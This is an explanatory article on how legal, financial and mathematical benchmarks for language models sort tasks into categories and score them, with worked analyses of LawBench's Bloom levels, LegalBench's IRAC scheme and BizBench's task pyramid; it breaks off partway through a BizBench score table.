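# Task Taxonomies in Legal, Financial and Mathematical Benchmarks for Large Language Models

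## Task categories, metrics and what a score is meant to show

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, which researchers use to compare models. Some benchmarks cover dozens of subjects, while others cover a single field. Law, finance and mathematics each have several of their own, including LawBench for Chinese law, BizBench for business and finance, and MathBench for mathematics from school arithmetic to university level.

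In legal, financial and mathematical benchmarks, designers usually sort the questions into categories, such as memorisation, understanding and application, or theory and applied problems. This sorting scheme is called a task taxonomy, and the designers publish a score for each category as well as a total. Category scores can suggest conclusions that a total does not, for instance that a model knows the law but cannot apply it, or that it can do the arithmetic in a company's accounts but cannot find the right figure to start from. Whether those conclusions are justified depends a good deal on how the designers built the benchmark.

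### The parts of a suite

A suite is a benchmark made of several tasks. Its designers start from a construct, which is the ability they want to measure, such as legal reasoning. Because they can't observe this ability directly, they divide it into categories and fill each category with tasks that stand in for it. A task is a set of items that share one instruction and one scoring rule, and an item is a single question with its reference answer or marking scheme. A metric turns each answer into a number. The designers average these numbers into task scores, task scores into category scores, and category scores into a total.

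GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, is a simple example of how a benchmark connects a construct, a task and a metric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) identifies the construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task as giving short answers to the word problems, and the metric as whether the final answer matches the reference. Somebody could dispute any of these choices. For example, a teacher who thinks reasoning shows in the working rather than the final answer would want a different metric for the same problems.

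Four metrics turn up again and again.

Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. A model that answers 150 of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly has an accuracy of 75%.

Exact match gives an answer 1 if its text is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, usually after the scoring program has removed capitals and punctuation. If the reference is "30 days", the answer "thirty days" scores 0. Exact match was the most common metric in the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed.

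F1 suits answers with several parts. It combines precision (P), the share of what the model gave that is correct, with recall (R), the share of the correct parts that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a judgment cites four statutes and a model lists five, three of them correct, the model's precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4, and its F1 score is about 0.67.

ROUGE-L compares free text with a reference text. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps, and uses its length to calculate precision and recall, which are usually combined into an F1 score. If the reference is "the court dismissed the appeal", the answer "the court allowed the appeal" scores 0.8 because it shares four of the five words, although it reports the opposite result. The correct answer "the judges rejected the challenge" scores 0.4 because it shares only the two uses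 of "the".

The choice of metric matters especially for category scores, because different categories often need different kinds of answer. If a suite tests recall with four-option multiple-choice questions and application with short essays marked by ROUGE-L, a model that guesses at random gets about 25% on recall, while a good essay may get 40% on application. The difference between the two category scores is therefore partly due to the metrics.

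### How weights change a ranking

Averaging scores involves a further choice. Suppose a hypothetical suite on tenancy law has ten tasks: two on recall, six on understanding and two on application. Two models take it and, to keep the arithmetic simple, each model's score is the same on every task within a category.

| | Recall (2 tasks) | Understanding (6 tasks) | Application (2 tasks) | Average over tasks | Average over categories |
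|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 80 | 50 | 68 | 60 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 70 | 64 | 66.7 |

For the same set of answers, Model A scores four points higher than Model B if the designers average over the ten tasks, but Model B scores almost seven points higher if they average over the three categories.

Any total of this kind is a weighted sum of category scores, with weights that add up to one. The average over tasks gives understanding a weight of 6/10, and the average over categories gives it 1/3. Model A leads by 20 points on understanding and trails by 20 on everything else, so if understanding has weight *w*, A's overall lead is

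20*w* − 20(1 − *w*) = 40*w* − 20

which is positive only when *w* is above one half. An average over items would bring in yet another set of weights, since some tasks have far more items than others.

Counting understanding three times as much as application would be fine if someone had decided that it matters three times as much in tenancy law, but the number of tasks in each category may only reflect which datasets were available. A model that leads in every category also leads under any set of positive weights, so readers can quickly check for that before worrying about the weighting.

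### Four ways to draw the categories

Legal, financial and mathematical benchmarks group tasks by four different criteria. The sample items below and the Tenancy Act are invented.

Some benchmark designers sort tasks by mental operation, such as whether the solver must remember, understand or apply something. "What notice period does section 12 of the Tenancy Act require?" would be classed as remembering.

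Other taxonomies follow the steps of a professional's reasoning. A lawyer with a new case finds the legal issue in the facts, states the rule that governs it, applies the rule and reaches a conclusion. Each step can have its own category. The first would include a question such as "A tenant has stopped paying rent because the roof leaks. What legal issue does this raise?"

Financial benchmarks often split a job into component skills, such as extracting a figure from a document and calculating with it. For example, the question "According to the accounts below, what did the company spend on repairs in 2022?" is meant to test only extraction.

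Mathematics benchmark designers can use the school system to sort tasks by stage or by subject. For example, "A landlord lets seven flats at 600 a month each. How much rent comes in every month?" is primary-school arithmetic.

That last item could also be classed as application if tasks are sorted by mental operation, or as calculation if they are sorted by component skill. So the categories of two suites may not match even where the items are nearly the same.

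The four bases also differ in how easily an outsider can check a label. Anyone with a syllabus can confirm that an item is primary-school arithmetic. It is also fairly easy to test whether an item needs a figure from the accounts, by removing the accounts and seeing if anyone can still answer. A label such as "understanding" is harder to check because it is a claim about what happens inside the solver, which can't be determined from the wording of the question. Education researchers have been arguing over labels of this kind since the 1950s.

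### Bloom's taxonomy

Most of the category names based on mental operations come from Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 classification of teaching goals, and LawBench takes its three levels directly from it. According to *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002), Benjamin Bloom, who worked at the University of Chicago's Board of Examinations, hoped that universities could spend less labour on their annual examinations by sharing test items, each filed under the goal it measured. A group of measurement specialists met about twice a year from 1949 to work out the classification.

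Teachers and researchers soon also used it to sort the goals and tests of existing courses into the categories and see how wide a range they covered. They nearly always found a heavy emphasis on recall, which gave them an argument for asking more of students.

Krathwohl, a member of the original group, co-led the 2001 revision, which changed the names of the levels from nouns to verbs and swapped the top two.

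| Level (2001) | Name in 1956 | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Knowledge | Retrieves relevant knowledge from long-term memory |
| Understand | Comprehension | Works out the meaning of a text, speech or picture |
| Apply | Application | Carries out a procedure in a given situation |
| Analyse | Analysis | Breaks material into parts and finds how they relate |
| Evaluate | Evaluation (then sixth) | Judges something against criteria or standards |
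| Create | Synthesis (then fifth) | Puts elements together into something new |

The revision also added a second dimension for the kind of knowledge involved, which can be factual, conceptual, procedural, or metacognitive (knowledge about thinking, including one's own). A teaching goal now fits in a grid, with the verb along one side and the kind of knowledge along the other. For example, "remember the parts of the Stamp Act" and "explain the consequences of the Stamp Act" differ in both verb and kind of knowledge.

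*Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (Bloom et al., 1956) proposed a cumulative hierarchy, in which each level builds on the ones below it. The levels therefore have a fixed order, unlike the categories in a filing system. If the simplest behaviour is A, the next level is AB and the one after that ABC. On this view, a student who can apply a principle must already know and understand it.

It has testable consequences, and the group tested two on Chicago's examinations. Problems that need only A should be easier than problems that need both A and B, and on the whole they were. Students who did well on simple problems and badly on complex ones should be more common than students with the reverse pattern, and they were. The group admitted that the evidence was "not entirely satisfactory" but saw an unmistakable trend. The support is weaker than it looks, since complex problems could be harder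 simply because there is more in them to get wrong. Both patterns would then appear even if nobody needed the lower level to master the higher one.

### Tests of the hierarchy on students

Later researchers tested the structure itself. If each level rests on the one directly below, marks on knowledge should predict marks on comprehension, and marks on comprehension should predict marks on application, but knowledge should have no separate, direct link to application. Madaus, Woods and Nuttall (1973), in *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy*, estimated all these links by regression, then repeated the analysis with a factor for general ability. The links depended very heavily on that factor, so a large part of the apparent hierarchy may just reflect able students doing well at every level.

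Larsen, Endo and colleagues (2022) summarise the other results of that period in *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy*. Kropp and colleagues (1966) found synthesis and evaluation in the wrong order, which is why the revision swapped them. Hill and McGaw (1981) found direct links between non-adjacent levels, such as comprehension and analysis. They also found, as Seddon had in 1978, that knowledge may not belong in the hierarchy, so the revision made it a separate dimension. Difficulty also does not reliably rise with level. *Creating an Empirically Derived Bloom's Wheel for Use as a Tool* cites two studies, from 1980 and 2011, in which an item's level did not necessarily match how hard students found it.

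Some evidence did support the taxonomy. Gallini (1983), in *A General Approach for Testing for Correlated Errors in Longitudinal Data*, fitted a statistical model to test results from pupils in grades 6 to 8 and found that analysis mostly came before synthesis and evaluation. But this finding covers only the top half of the scale, and all the pupils came from a programme for the gifted.

All of these studies infer a structure from test scores. An experiment can test whether practising the lower level helps with the higher one, which is closer to what teachers want to know. Agarwal (2019), in *Retrieval practice & Bloom's taxonomy*, gave middle-school and college students practice quizzes made up of fact questions, higher-order questions or a mixture. Students who practised on higher-order or mixed questions did better on a later higher-order test, but those who practised only on facts did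 not. This counts against the idea that memorising facts by itself improves higher-order performance. It does not prove that facts are useless for complex thinking, since the higher-order questions presumably included facts too.

The taxonomy's defenders have openly conceded a lot about its hierarchy. Anderson's *Rethinking Bloom's Taxonomy* (1999), written while he and Krathwohl were leading the revision, keeps the principle that complexity rises from level to level but no longer claims a cumulative hierarchy in all cases, partly because different fields seem to call for different kinds of thinking. Krathwohl says that the levels may overlap. For example, explaining something, which counts as understanding, can be more complex than carrying out a routine procedure, which counts as applying. He still argues that the midpoints of the levels, meaning their typical cases, probably run from simple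 to complex. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revising opinions about Bloom's taxonomy* adds that the levels were never ranked by importance and that factual knowledge plays a part at every level.

This position is reasonable for a teacher planning a course, but much less useful for interpreting benchmark scores. If the hierarchy were strict, a model could not fail at remembering and succeed at applying, and a high score on memory with a low score on application would show exactly where the model's ability stops. Neither conclusion follows from the relaxed version.

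### What the levels can tell a benchmark designer

Two other problems matter even more for models than the order of the levels. Anderson argued that virtually every real problem needs several mental processes at once, so a label such as "application" names only one of them. Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, found some evidence of this in language models. They had another model assign a Bloom level to each step of the reasoning that seven models wrote out while solving mathematics problems. Two human annotators who checked a sample agreed closely with the labels. Applying accounted for between 27% and 44% of the steps, depending on the model. Remembering, understanding, analysing and evaluating made up nearly all the rest, and creating hardly appeared. The labels describe what the models wrote, which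 may not match how they arrived at their answers. Still, if solving an "application" problem involves all these processes, a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of them.

Bloom and his colleagues described the second problem in 1956. In their example, two students solve the same algebra problem. One has never seen it and reasons from general principles, while the other remembers the solution from class, and their papers look the same. The group concluded that nobody can assign an item to a level without knowing, or assuming, what the examinees have met before. A teacher has a fair idea of what a class has met, but a benchmark's designers can seldom inspect a language model's training data, which often includes a large part of the public internet. An item they wrote to test reasoning may only test recall if the model saw a close copy in training, a problem that researchers call contamination.

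A question's wording is not a reliable guide to its level either. Larsen and colleagues classified 940 biology questions, most of them from courses at one American university, and found no clear relationship between the words of the prompt and the mental process the question called for. An instruction that begins with "analyse" may ask for something the student has memorised, so a designer who sorts tasks by verb may misclassify them. Larsen and colleagues instead used three trained coders, who agreed well at first, though far from perfectly, and settled the remaining cases by discussion.

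Benchmark designers can still use Bloom's levels for their original purpose, which is to check coverage. It is useful to know that nine in ten tasks require recall, whether or not the levels correspond to separate mental abilities. Treating the scores at three levels as measurements of three abilities requires further evidence.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the trait or ability the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, which uses tests to study traits, such as personality, that can't be measured directly. Bean and colleagues apply it to benchmarks. If a legal suite has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense good at legal reasoning. A high score may mean nothing or may mislead when the suite's construct validity is low.

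The concept has several parts, and each suggests something to ask of a legal benchmark.

A benchmark has content validity if its items represent all the important aspects of the ability it is meant to measure. A legal benchmark, for example, would need to include drafting and advice to clients as well as the multiple-choice questions readily available from bar examinations. Gaps in coverage can be hard to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them would not predict success on the same problems with larger numbers.

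Convergent validity asks whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability. *Do the models that lead on this suite's application tasks also lead when a different team tests them on applying the law to facts?*

Discriminant validity requires that scores agree less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. One check is whether the application score ranks models any differently from a general reading test or the suite's own memorisation score. This is the most awkward check for a task taxonomy, because if all the categories put the models in the same order, by the same margins, it is hard to say what separate abilities they measure.

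Predictive validity looks outward, to later performance. *When a law firm puts two models to work, does the one with the higher score write memos that need fewer corrections?*

A benchmark suite can be valid in one respect but not in another. A bar examination for models might cover the syllabus thoroughly but be a poor predictor of which model writes the better memo. A valid total score also does not guarantee that the scores for each task category are valid. A suite may be good evidence of general legal ability even if the line between its "understanding" and "application" tasks is close to arbitrary.

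## Legal suites: levels of knowledge and steps of legal reasoning

LawBench (2023), which covers Chinese law, sorts its tasks into three levels from Bloom's taxonomy. LegalBench (2023), which mostly covers American law, sorts its tasks by the steps of a lawyer's reasoning. LawBench is easier to analyze because it reports model scores for each task, so anyone can recompute the averages.

### LawBench's three levels

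Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) built LawBench for China's civil-law system. Judges in civil-law systems base their decisions on written statutes, while judges in common-law countries such as the United States also rely heavily on precedent. The suite therefore has several tasks on reciting statutes and matching them to facts. The designers left out tasks on finding similar past cases because the documents were too long for most models of the time.

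*LawBench* uses the first three of Bloom's six levels, with two tasks under memorisation, ten under understanding and eight under applying. The conference version (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the boundaries between the higher levels are too hard to draw. The table shows about half of the tasks, with the scores of GPT-4, the best model in the 2023 tests.

| Level | Task | What the model must do | Source | Metric | GPT-4 |
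|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Article recitation | Recite a numbered article of law | National law database | ROUGE-L | 15.4 |
| Memorisation | Knowledge questions | Choose one of four answers | JEC-QA | Accuracy | 55.2 |
| Understanding | Proofreading | Correct a sentence from a legal document | CAIL2022 | F0.5 | 12.5 |
| Understanding | Reading comprehension | Find the answer in a judgment | CAIL2019 | F1 on words | 56.5 |
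| Understanding | Argument mining | Pick the defence point that disputes the plaintiff's claim | CAIL2022 | Accuracy | 61.2 |
| Understanding | Event detection | List the events in a sentence | LEVEN | F1 | 78.8 |
| Applying | Article prediction | Name the articles that fit the facts | CAIL2018 | F1 | 52.5 |
| Applying | Prison-term prediction | Predict the sentence in months | CAIL2018 | Log-distance | 82.6 |
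| Applying | Case analysis | Choose one of four answers about a case | JEC-QA | Accuracy | 48.6 |
| Applying | Damages calculation | Work out the sum involved in a crime | LAIC2021 | Accuracy | 77.6 |
| Applying | Consultation | Answer a member of the public | Legal advice website | ROUGE-L | 19.7 |

JEC-QA is a collection of questions from China's national judicial examination, CAIL and LAIC are competitions in legal AI, and LEVEN is a dataset of events in legal documents. F0.5 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, so a model loses more points for changing correct text than for missing an error. GPT-4 often changed correct text, which explains much of its score of 12.5 on proofreading.

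Fei and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks involve abilities from several levels and say they classified each under its main one. Their sample items can fit these levels loosely. The reading-comprehension sample gives a paragraph about a loan dispute and asks who borrowed the money, which requires careful reading but no legal knowledge. The article-prediction sample gives the facts of an unpaid credit card and the charge, fraud, and the correct answer is Article 196 of the Criminal Code. Because the prompt names the charge, much of the remaining work is recalling the article number, yet the task is classified as applying.

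Charge prediction, a separate task, reverses this by giving the model the article number and asking for the charge. The designers wanted these tasks to follow a judge's order of work, from article to charge to sentence. Judging by the samples, though, the prompts for the article and charge tasks each contain much of the answer to the other task.

Even the designers apply their labels inconsistently. Their table lists proofreading under understanding, but when the 2024 paper compares LawBench with another Chinese suite, it counts proofreading among the "critical legal application tasks" that the other suite lacks.

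They also expected the levels to build on each other, as in Bloom's original hierarchy. The 2024 paper predicts that a model with a poor memory of the law will also do poorly at article prediction, but its results don't show this. Of the eight models in its main table, Wisdom-Interrogatory, which its developers had trained on legal text, was the best at recitation with 43.1 but scored only 32.8 on article prediction. InternLM2-20B, a general Chinese model, was the worst at recitation with 12.0 and the second best at article prediction with 70.0. These results suggest that word-for-word recitation is a poor measure of the knowledge needed to apply the law. They don't refute the hierarchy, because a model may be able to identify which article forbids theft without being able to recite it.

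### Why memorisation looks hardest

GPT-4's average zero-shot scores, obtained with no worked example in the prompt, were 35.3 on memorisation, 54.4 on understanding and 54.1 on applying. At face value, GPT-4 was much worse at remembering the law than at understanding or applying it.

It mostly comes from the metrics. The following averages group the same 20 task scores by both level and metric, with the number of tasks in brackets.

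| Metric | Memorisation | Understanding | Applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 15.4 (1) | 37.9 (1) | 23.6 (2) |
| Accuracy | 55.2 (1) | 52.6 (2) | 63.1 (2) |
| F1 on labels | – | 63.4 (3) | 47.2 (2) |
| F1 on words or phrases | – | 66.1 (3) | – |
| F0.5 | – | 12.5 (1) | – |
| Log-distance | – | – | 82.3 (2) |

Across all levels, GPT-4 averages 25 on the four ROUGE-L tasks and 57 on the five accuracy tasks. Half of the memorisation tasks use ROUGE-L, compared with a tenth of the understanding tasks and a quarter of the applying tasks. The memorisation average of 35.3 is the midpoint of GPT-4's scores on two tasks, one using ROUGE-L, a harsh metric, and the other using an ordinary metric, and neither score is close to 35.

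The low recitation score partly reflects a real failure. A model that had memorized the articles would score close to 100, and Fei and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes invented the text of an article or answered as if a law did not exist. But the scores of 15.4 for recitation and 19.7 for consultation are not comparable with the 55.2 on multiple choice. The designers warn that ROUGE-L may not agree well with human judgment.

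### The prison-term score

At the other end of the scale is log-distance, which LawBench uses for two prison-term tasks. They differ in whether the prompt includes the text of the statute. The LawBench papers describe the metric only in words. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, give the formula. If the court imposed *c* months and the model predicted *m* months, the score for that case is

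1 − |ln(*m* + 1) − ln(*c* + 1)| / ln 216

and the task score is the average over all cases, multiplied by 100. An answer in which the scoring program can't find a length of time gets zero.

Suppose the court imposed a sentence of 12 months and the model predicted 24. The difference between ln 25 and ln 13 is 0.654, and ln 216 is 5.375, so the prediction scores 1 − 0.654/5.375, or 0.88, even though it is double the actual sentence.

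The competition that supplied these cases scored predictions much more strictly. According to *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022), its scoring rule uses the same difference of logarithms but awards marks in steps. A difference of up to 0.2 earns full marks, each further 0.2 deducts a fifth of full marks, and anything above 1 earns nothing.

| Prediction, when the court imposed 12 months | LawBench | CAIL2018 competition |
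|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 97 | 100 |
| 18 months | 93 | 80 |
| 24 months | 88 | 40 |
| 36 months | 81 | 0 |
| 60 months | 71 | 0 |

(The 2024 LawBench paper describes nearly all of its metrics as the official ones for their datasets, which is hard to square with this.)

Using logarithms is sensible because an error of six months matters more in a one-year sentence than in a ten-year one, but the scale is too generous. A program that always answered "one year" would score above 70 on every case with a sentence between two months and five years. GPT-4 scored 82.6, which is what a model would get if all its predictions were wrong by a factor of about two and a half.

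Without the two prison-term tasks, GPT-4's average for applying falls from 54.1 to 44.6. Removing article recitation as well raises its memorisation average to 55.2, just above understanding at 54.4, which gives the order expected from Bloom's taxonomy. Neither this ranking nor the original is reliable, because removing three of the 20 tasks is enough to change the order.

The number of tasks per level also affects the overall score. LawBench averages over tasks, so memorisation has a weight of 10%, understanding 50% and applying 40%. In the 2024 results, Qwen-1.5-72B, a general Chinese model, leads GPT-4 by 3.9 points on this average. If the three levels had equal weights, its lead would be 7.7 points, because memorisation, where it leads by 17.5 points, would count for a third of the score instead of a tenth.

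### One fair comparison

LawBench contains one pair of tasks that differ in level but share a source, a format and a metric. Knowledge questions (memorisation) and case analysis (applying) both use four-option items from JEC-QA and are scored by accuracy. GPT-4 scored 55.2 on the first and 48.6 on the second.

Each task has 500 items, so a score *p*, written as a proportion, has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500), or about 2.2 points here. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 12.8 points. GPT-4 was therefore probably a little worse at the case questions, but the gap could be tiny. When the prompt included a worked example, the scores were 54.8 and 49.6, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

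Qwen-1.5-72B shows a similar gap, with scores of 76.4 and 70.4. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both models answered the same items and would both show a gap if the sampled case questions happened to be hard.

Even if the gap is real, it would have more than one explanation. The case questions can require arithmetic and reading several paragraphs, and a model must know the relevant rule before it can apply it. This is still LawBench's best evidence on whether applying is harder than remembering, but it supports a much more modest claim than any of the level averages do.

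### Unreadable answers and a suspicious score

A model can score zero on a LawBench question without giving a wrong answer. LawBench uses rules to search each response for an option, a number or a phrase. If the rules find nothing, Fei and colleagues call the response an abstention, whether the model refused to discuss the law or ignored the requested format. In multiple-choice tasks, an abstention counts as wrong, and so does a response in which the rules find two options.

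Fuzi-Mingcha, a law-tuned model, scored 7.8 on the knowledge questions and 7.0 on case analysis, where random guessing would score about 25. A model is unlikely to score so far below chance through ignorance, so the most likely explanation is that many of its responses were unusable. If so, its "memorisation" and "applying" scores partly measure how well it follows instructions.

Damages calculation has the opposite problem, because a response is marked correct if any number in it matches the reference. The rules check every number because models tend to write out their whole calculation. A model that reaches the right figure partway through but gives a different final answer still gets the mark.

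Only six of the 20 tasks score each item as either right or wrong, according to AIMS's *LawBench* page, part of a Stanford collection of models' answers to individual benchmark items. These are the five accuracy tasks and one on identifying the point in dispute. A model that averages 54 on a level therefore hasn't necessarily got 54% of the items right.

Fuzi-Mingcha also scored 97.59 on reading comprehension, where every other model in the 2023 tests scored below 65, and Fei and colleagues suspected contamination. (Their text places the score in task 2-4, but their table shows it belongs to task 2-5.) In the 2024 version, they add that the model's developers may have trained it on similar tasks or on the test items themselves.

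Without that single score, Fuzi-Mingcha's average for understanding drops from 30.1 to 22.6. The score also makes Fuzi-Mingcha narrowly the best law-tuned model of 2023, with an overall average of 33.05 against 32.76 for ChatLaw-13B. Excluding the task for both models puts ChatLaw ahead by 32.4 to 29.7.

### Law-tuned models against general models

Nine of the 51 models in the 2023 tests were law-tuned, meaning their developers had further trained an existing model on legal text or legal questions. But general models took the top six places. GPT-4 averaged 52.4, almost 20 points more than the law-tuned Fuzi-Mingcha.

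Legal training still helped. Fei and colleagues compared three law-tuned models with the models they started from, and each had improved and abstained less often, but the developers had started from weak models. General models usually did better when the prompt included a worked example, while the score of the law-tuned Fuzi-Mingcha fell from 33.1 to 28.8. Fei and colleagues think that training almost entirely on legal instructions had damaged its ability to follow other ones.

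The level averages are little help here because they can hide large differences between tasks. Wisdom-Interrogatory scored 43.1 on recitation, by far the highest score and nearly three times GPT-4's, but 15.4 on the knowledge questions, well below chance. Its memorisation average was 29.2, compared with 35.3 for GPT-4, so a reader who saw only the averages would conclude that GPT-4 had the better memory for Chinese statutes.

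Hu and colleagues report some of the most recent LawBench scores, for models from late 2025 on three of the applying tasks. The first two rows of the table come from Fei and colleagues, for comparison.

| Model | Article prediction | Charge prediction | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52.5 | 42.0 | 82.6 |
| Wisdom-Interrogatory | 32.8 | 35.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.1 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.8 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
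| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.9 | 63.7 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2 | 53.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with legal training | 84.8 | 66.6 | 85.4 |

Article-prediction scores clearly separate the newer models from GPT-4, but prison-term scores hardly do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a lower prison-term score than Wisdom-Interrogatory, a 2023 model that does less than half as well at naming the right articles. Converting the scores back into errors shows the change in prison-term prediction more clearly. GPT-4's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 2.5, and GPT-5.1's by about 1.9.

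The last two rows support the earlier diagnosis about weak starting points. After Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on 2.7 million examples built from court documents, it had the highest charge-prediction score of all the models they tested. *PoliLegalLM* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for its own law-tuned model, which beat models of its size on LawBench and LexEval and was competitive with much larger ones.

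Both teams, however, trained on tasks very similar to those in the tests. Hu and colleagues rewarded their model with measures such as F1 and accuracy, which they also used to evaluate it. Huang and colleagues included 67,913 examples on memorising legal articles and began their fine-tuning with charges, applicable laws and penalties. Neither practice is cheating, and Hu and colleagues kept their test cases separate from the training data. But a model trained this way may score much higher on "applying" tasks without getting better at other kinds of legal problems.

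A better test of the wider ability would include tasks unlike those in the training, or have a lawyer read the answers. Fei, Zhang and colleagues partly did the second in *InternLM-Law*. They ran their law-tuned model on all 20 LawBench tasks and also had people evaluate its answers to a harder version of the consultation task.

### LegalBench and the steps of legal reasoning

In *LegalBench*, Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) proposed sorting tasks by issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC), a framework that lawyers already use. They published an initial 44 tasks and asked lawyers and computer scientists to contribute more. The full suite, *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), has 162 tasks and 40 authors, many of them at law schools, and adds categories for interpretation and rhetoric. The examples below again use an invented Tenancy Act.

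| Category | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Spot the legal question in some facts | Does this tenant's complaint raise a question about repairs? |
| Rule | State the relevant law | How much notice must a landlord give? |
| Application | Explain how the rule bears on the facts | Explain whether six weeks' notice was enough. |
| Conclusion | Give the outcome | Was the notice valid, yes or no? |
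| Interpretation | Work out what a legal text means | Does this clause allow the tenant to sublet? |
| Rhetoric | Recognise the role of a passage in an argument | Is the judge defining a term here? |

Guha and colleagues use the same kind of problem for application and conclusion tasks but ask for different answers. For a conclusion task, the model gives only the outcome, and a program compares it with the correct label. For an application task, the model writes an explanation, and a person with legal training marks it on two points. The explanation should be free of errors, such as a misstated rule or a mistake in arithmetic, and it should contain analysis, meaning inferences that connect the facts to the rule.

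The second point is needed because a model can reach the right conclusion with missing or invented reasoning. Suppose the Tenancy Act requires two months' notice and the landlord gave six weeks. A model that writes "The Act requires two months' notice. The landlord gave six weeks. The notice was invalid" states the rule, the facts and the right result, but omits the connecting step that six weeks is shorter than two months. A model that answers "No, because the landlord forgot to sign the letter" gets full marks for the conclusion, although its reason is made up.

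This design isolates a step in the reasoning better than LawBench's does, since the facts and the rule can stay the same. The two scores still aren't on the same scale, because a guess has a 50% chance of being right on a yes-or-no conclusion and almost no chance on an explanation. So a model that scores 80 on conclusion and 65 on application is not necessarily 15 points worse at application. The application score is also expensive, because a lawyer has to mark every new model's answers.

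Like Bloom's levels, the IRAC categories depend on one another. A model can't apply a rule it has misunderstood, and lawyers often go back to look for a new issue after seeing what outcome a rule produces. The advantage of IRAC is that a lawyer can tell from reading an item whether it tests identifying the issue or the outcome.

Hu and colleagues also tested the late-2025 models on three LegalBench tasks. On New York judicial ethics, GPT-5.1 led with 83.6%, and their own law-tuned Qwen3-8B reached only 68.8%. But the Qwen model came first on a task about causality in legal reasoning, with 96.4% against 94.6% for GPT-5.1. All the scores on that task are very close to multiples of 1/55, which suggests that the test had 55 items and the Qwen model won by one question.

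In the third task, the model must give an amount of tax. The metric is the average squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and correct amounts, so lower is better. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, scored 0.25, while GPT-5.1 scored 7.05. If GPT-5.1 made the same proportional error on every item, its answers would all be wrong by a factor of about 14, which is hard to believe when it does well on the other two tasks. A few extreme values are a more plausible cause. If the scoring program read one answer in twenty as 1 instead of 100,000, those answers alone would add 6.6 to the average. LawBench's log-distance hides large errors, whereas a few large errors can dominate the average in this metric.

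### LexEval and LEXam

Later suites altered both schemes. *LexEval* (2024), another suite for Chinese law, has six levels: memorisation, understanding, logic inference, discrimination, generation and ethics. Discrimination here means telling things apart, such as deciding which of several cases is most similar to a given one. The ethics level includes a task on bias, and the memorisation level adds one on how the law has changed over time.

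The more useful change is that 19 of LexEval's 23 tasks are multiple choice and scored by accuracy, as AIMS also notes on its *LexEval* page. These tasks cover every level except generation, so differing metrics don't distort a comparison between memorisation and logic inference, as they do between memorisation and applying in LawBench. The items may still differ in difficulty for other reasons.

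LawBench tests named-entity recognition, the extraction of names and objects from a sentence, by having the model choose among options, which is easier than producing the list itself. Scores on the four generation tasks are almost certain to be low, but because all four use ROUGE-L, nobody can tell how much of this is due to the difficulty of legal writing and how much to the harshness of the metric.

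LexEval also draws much of its material from the same sources as LawBench, including JEC-QA and several years of CAIL. Agreement between the two suites is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between suites with separate material, and a model trained on those datasets could do well on both. The suites label tasks differently, however, with proofreading under understanding in LawBench but under discrimination in LexEval.

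*LEXam* (Fan et al., 2025) takes its questions from 340 real law exams and does not classify them by cognitive level. Each question is labelled with its area of law, its jurisdiction and the course it came from, such as comparative private law. These labels are easy to verify and can show that a model is weaker in one subject than another, but not which step of the reasoning goes wrong.

LEXam instead varies the question format, with open questions, four-option multiple-choice questions and a deliberately altered version of the multiple-choice questions. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes an open-question prompt that calls for a structured analysis like an exam answer, and a multiple-choice prompt with instructions to analyse the facts, explain the relevant rules and justify the choice. Those instructions closely resemble the steps of IRAC.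 But the dataset's reference answers do not include step-by-step reasoning, so a researcher who wanted to score each step separately would first have to write down what a good version of that step looks like.

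## Financial suites: knowledge, number extraction and answers written as code

BizBench, a suite for business and finance, includes the step-by-step solutions that LEXam lacks. The reference solution to each calculation question is a short Python program that calculates the answer from the figures in the question. Models must also write a program, and running it produces their answer. Researchers call this format program synthesis.

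*BizBench* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Krumdick and colleagues, 2023) divides financial question answering into component skills and tests them separately and together. Krumdick, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues (2024) published the suite at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

### Eight tasks in a pyramid

The benchmark presents its three categories as a pyramid, with program synthesis at the top and domain knowledge and quantity extraction as its building blocks. Calculating a company's profit margin, for example, requires knowing the formula and finding the right figures in the accounts. The scores below are GPT-4's from early 2024, when it beat the 15 other models on seven of the eight tasks.

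| Category | Task | Test items | What the model must do | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | FinKnow | 877 | Answer multiple-choice questions on finance, accounting, economics and business ethics | 80.1 |
| Domain knowledge | FormulaEval | 50 | Complete the code for a financial formula | 100 |
| Quantity extraction | ConvFinQA subset | 916 | Find a figure in a company report | 94.0 |
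| Quantity extraction | TAT-QA subset | 248 | Find a figure in a table or text | 90.3 |
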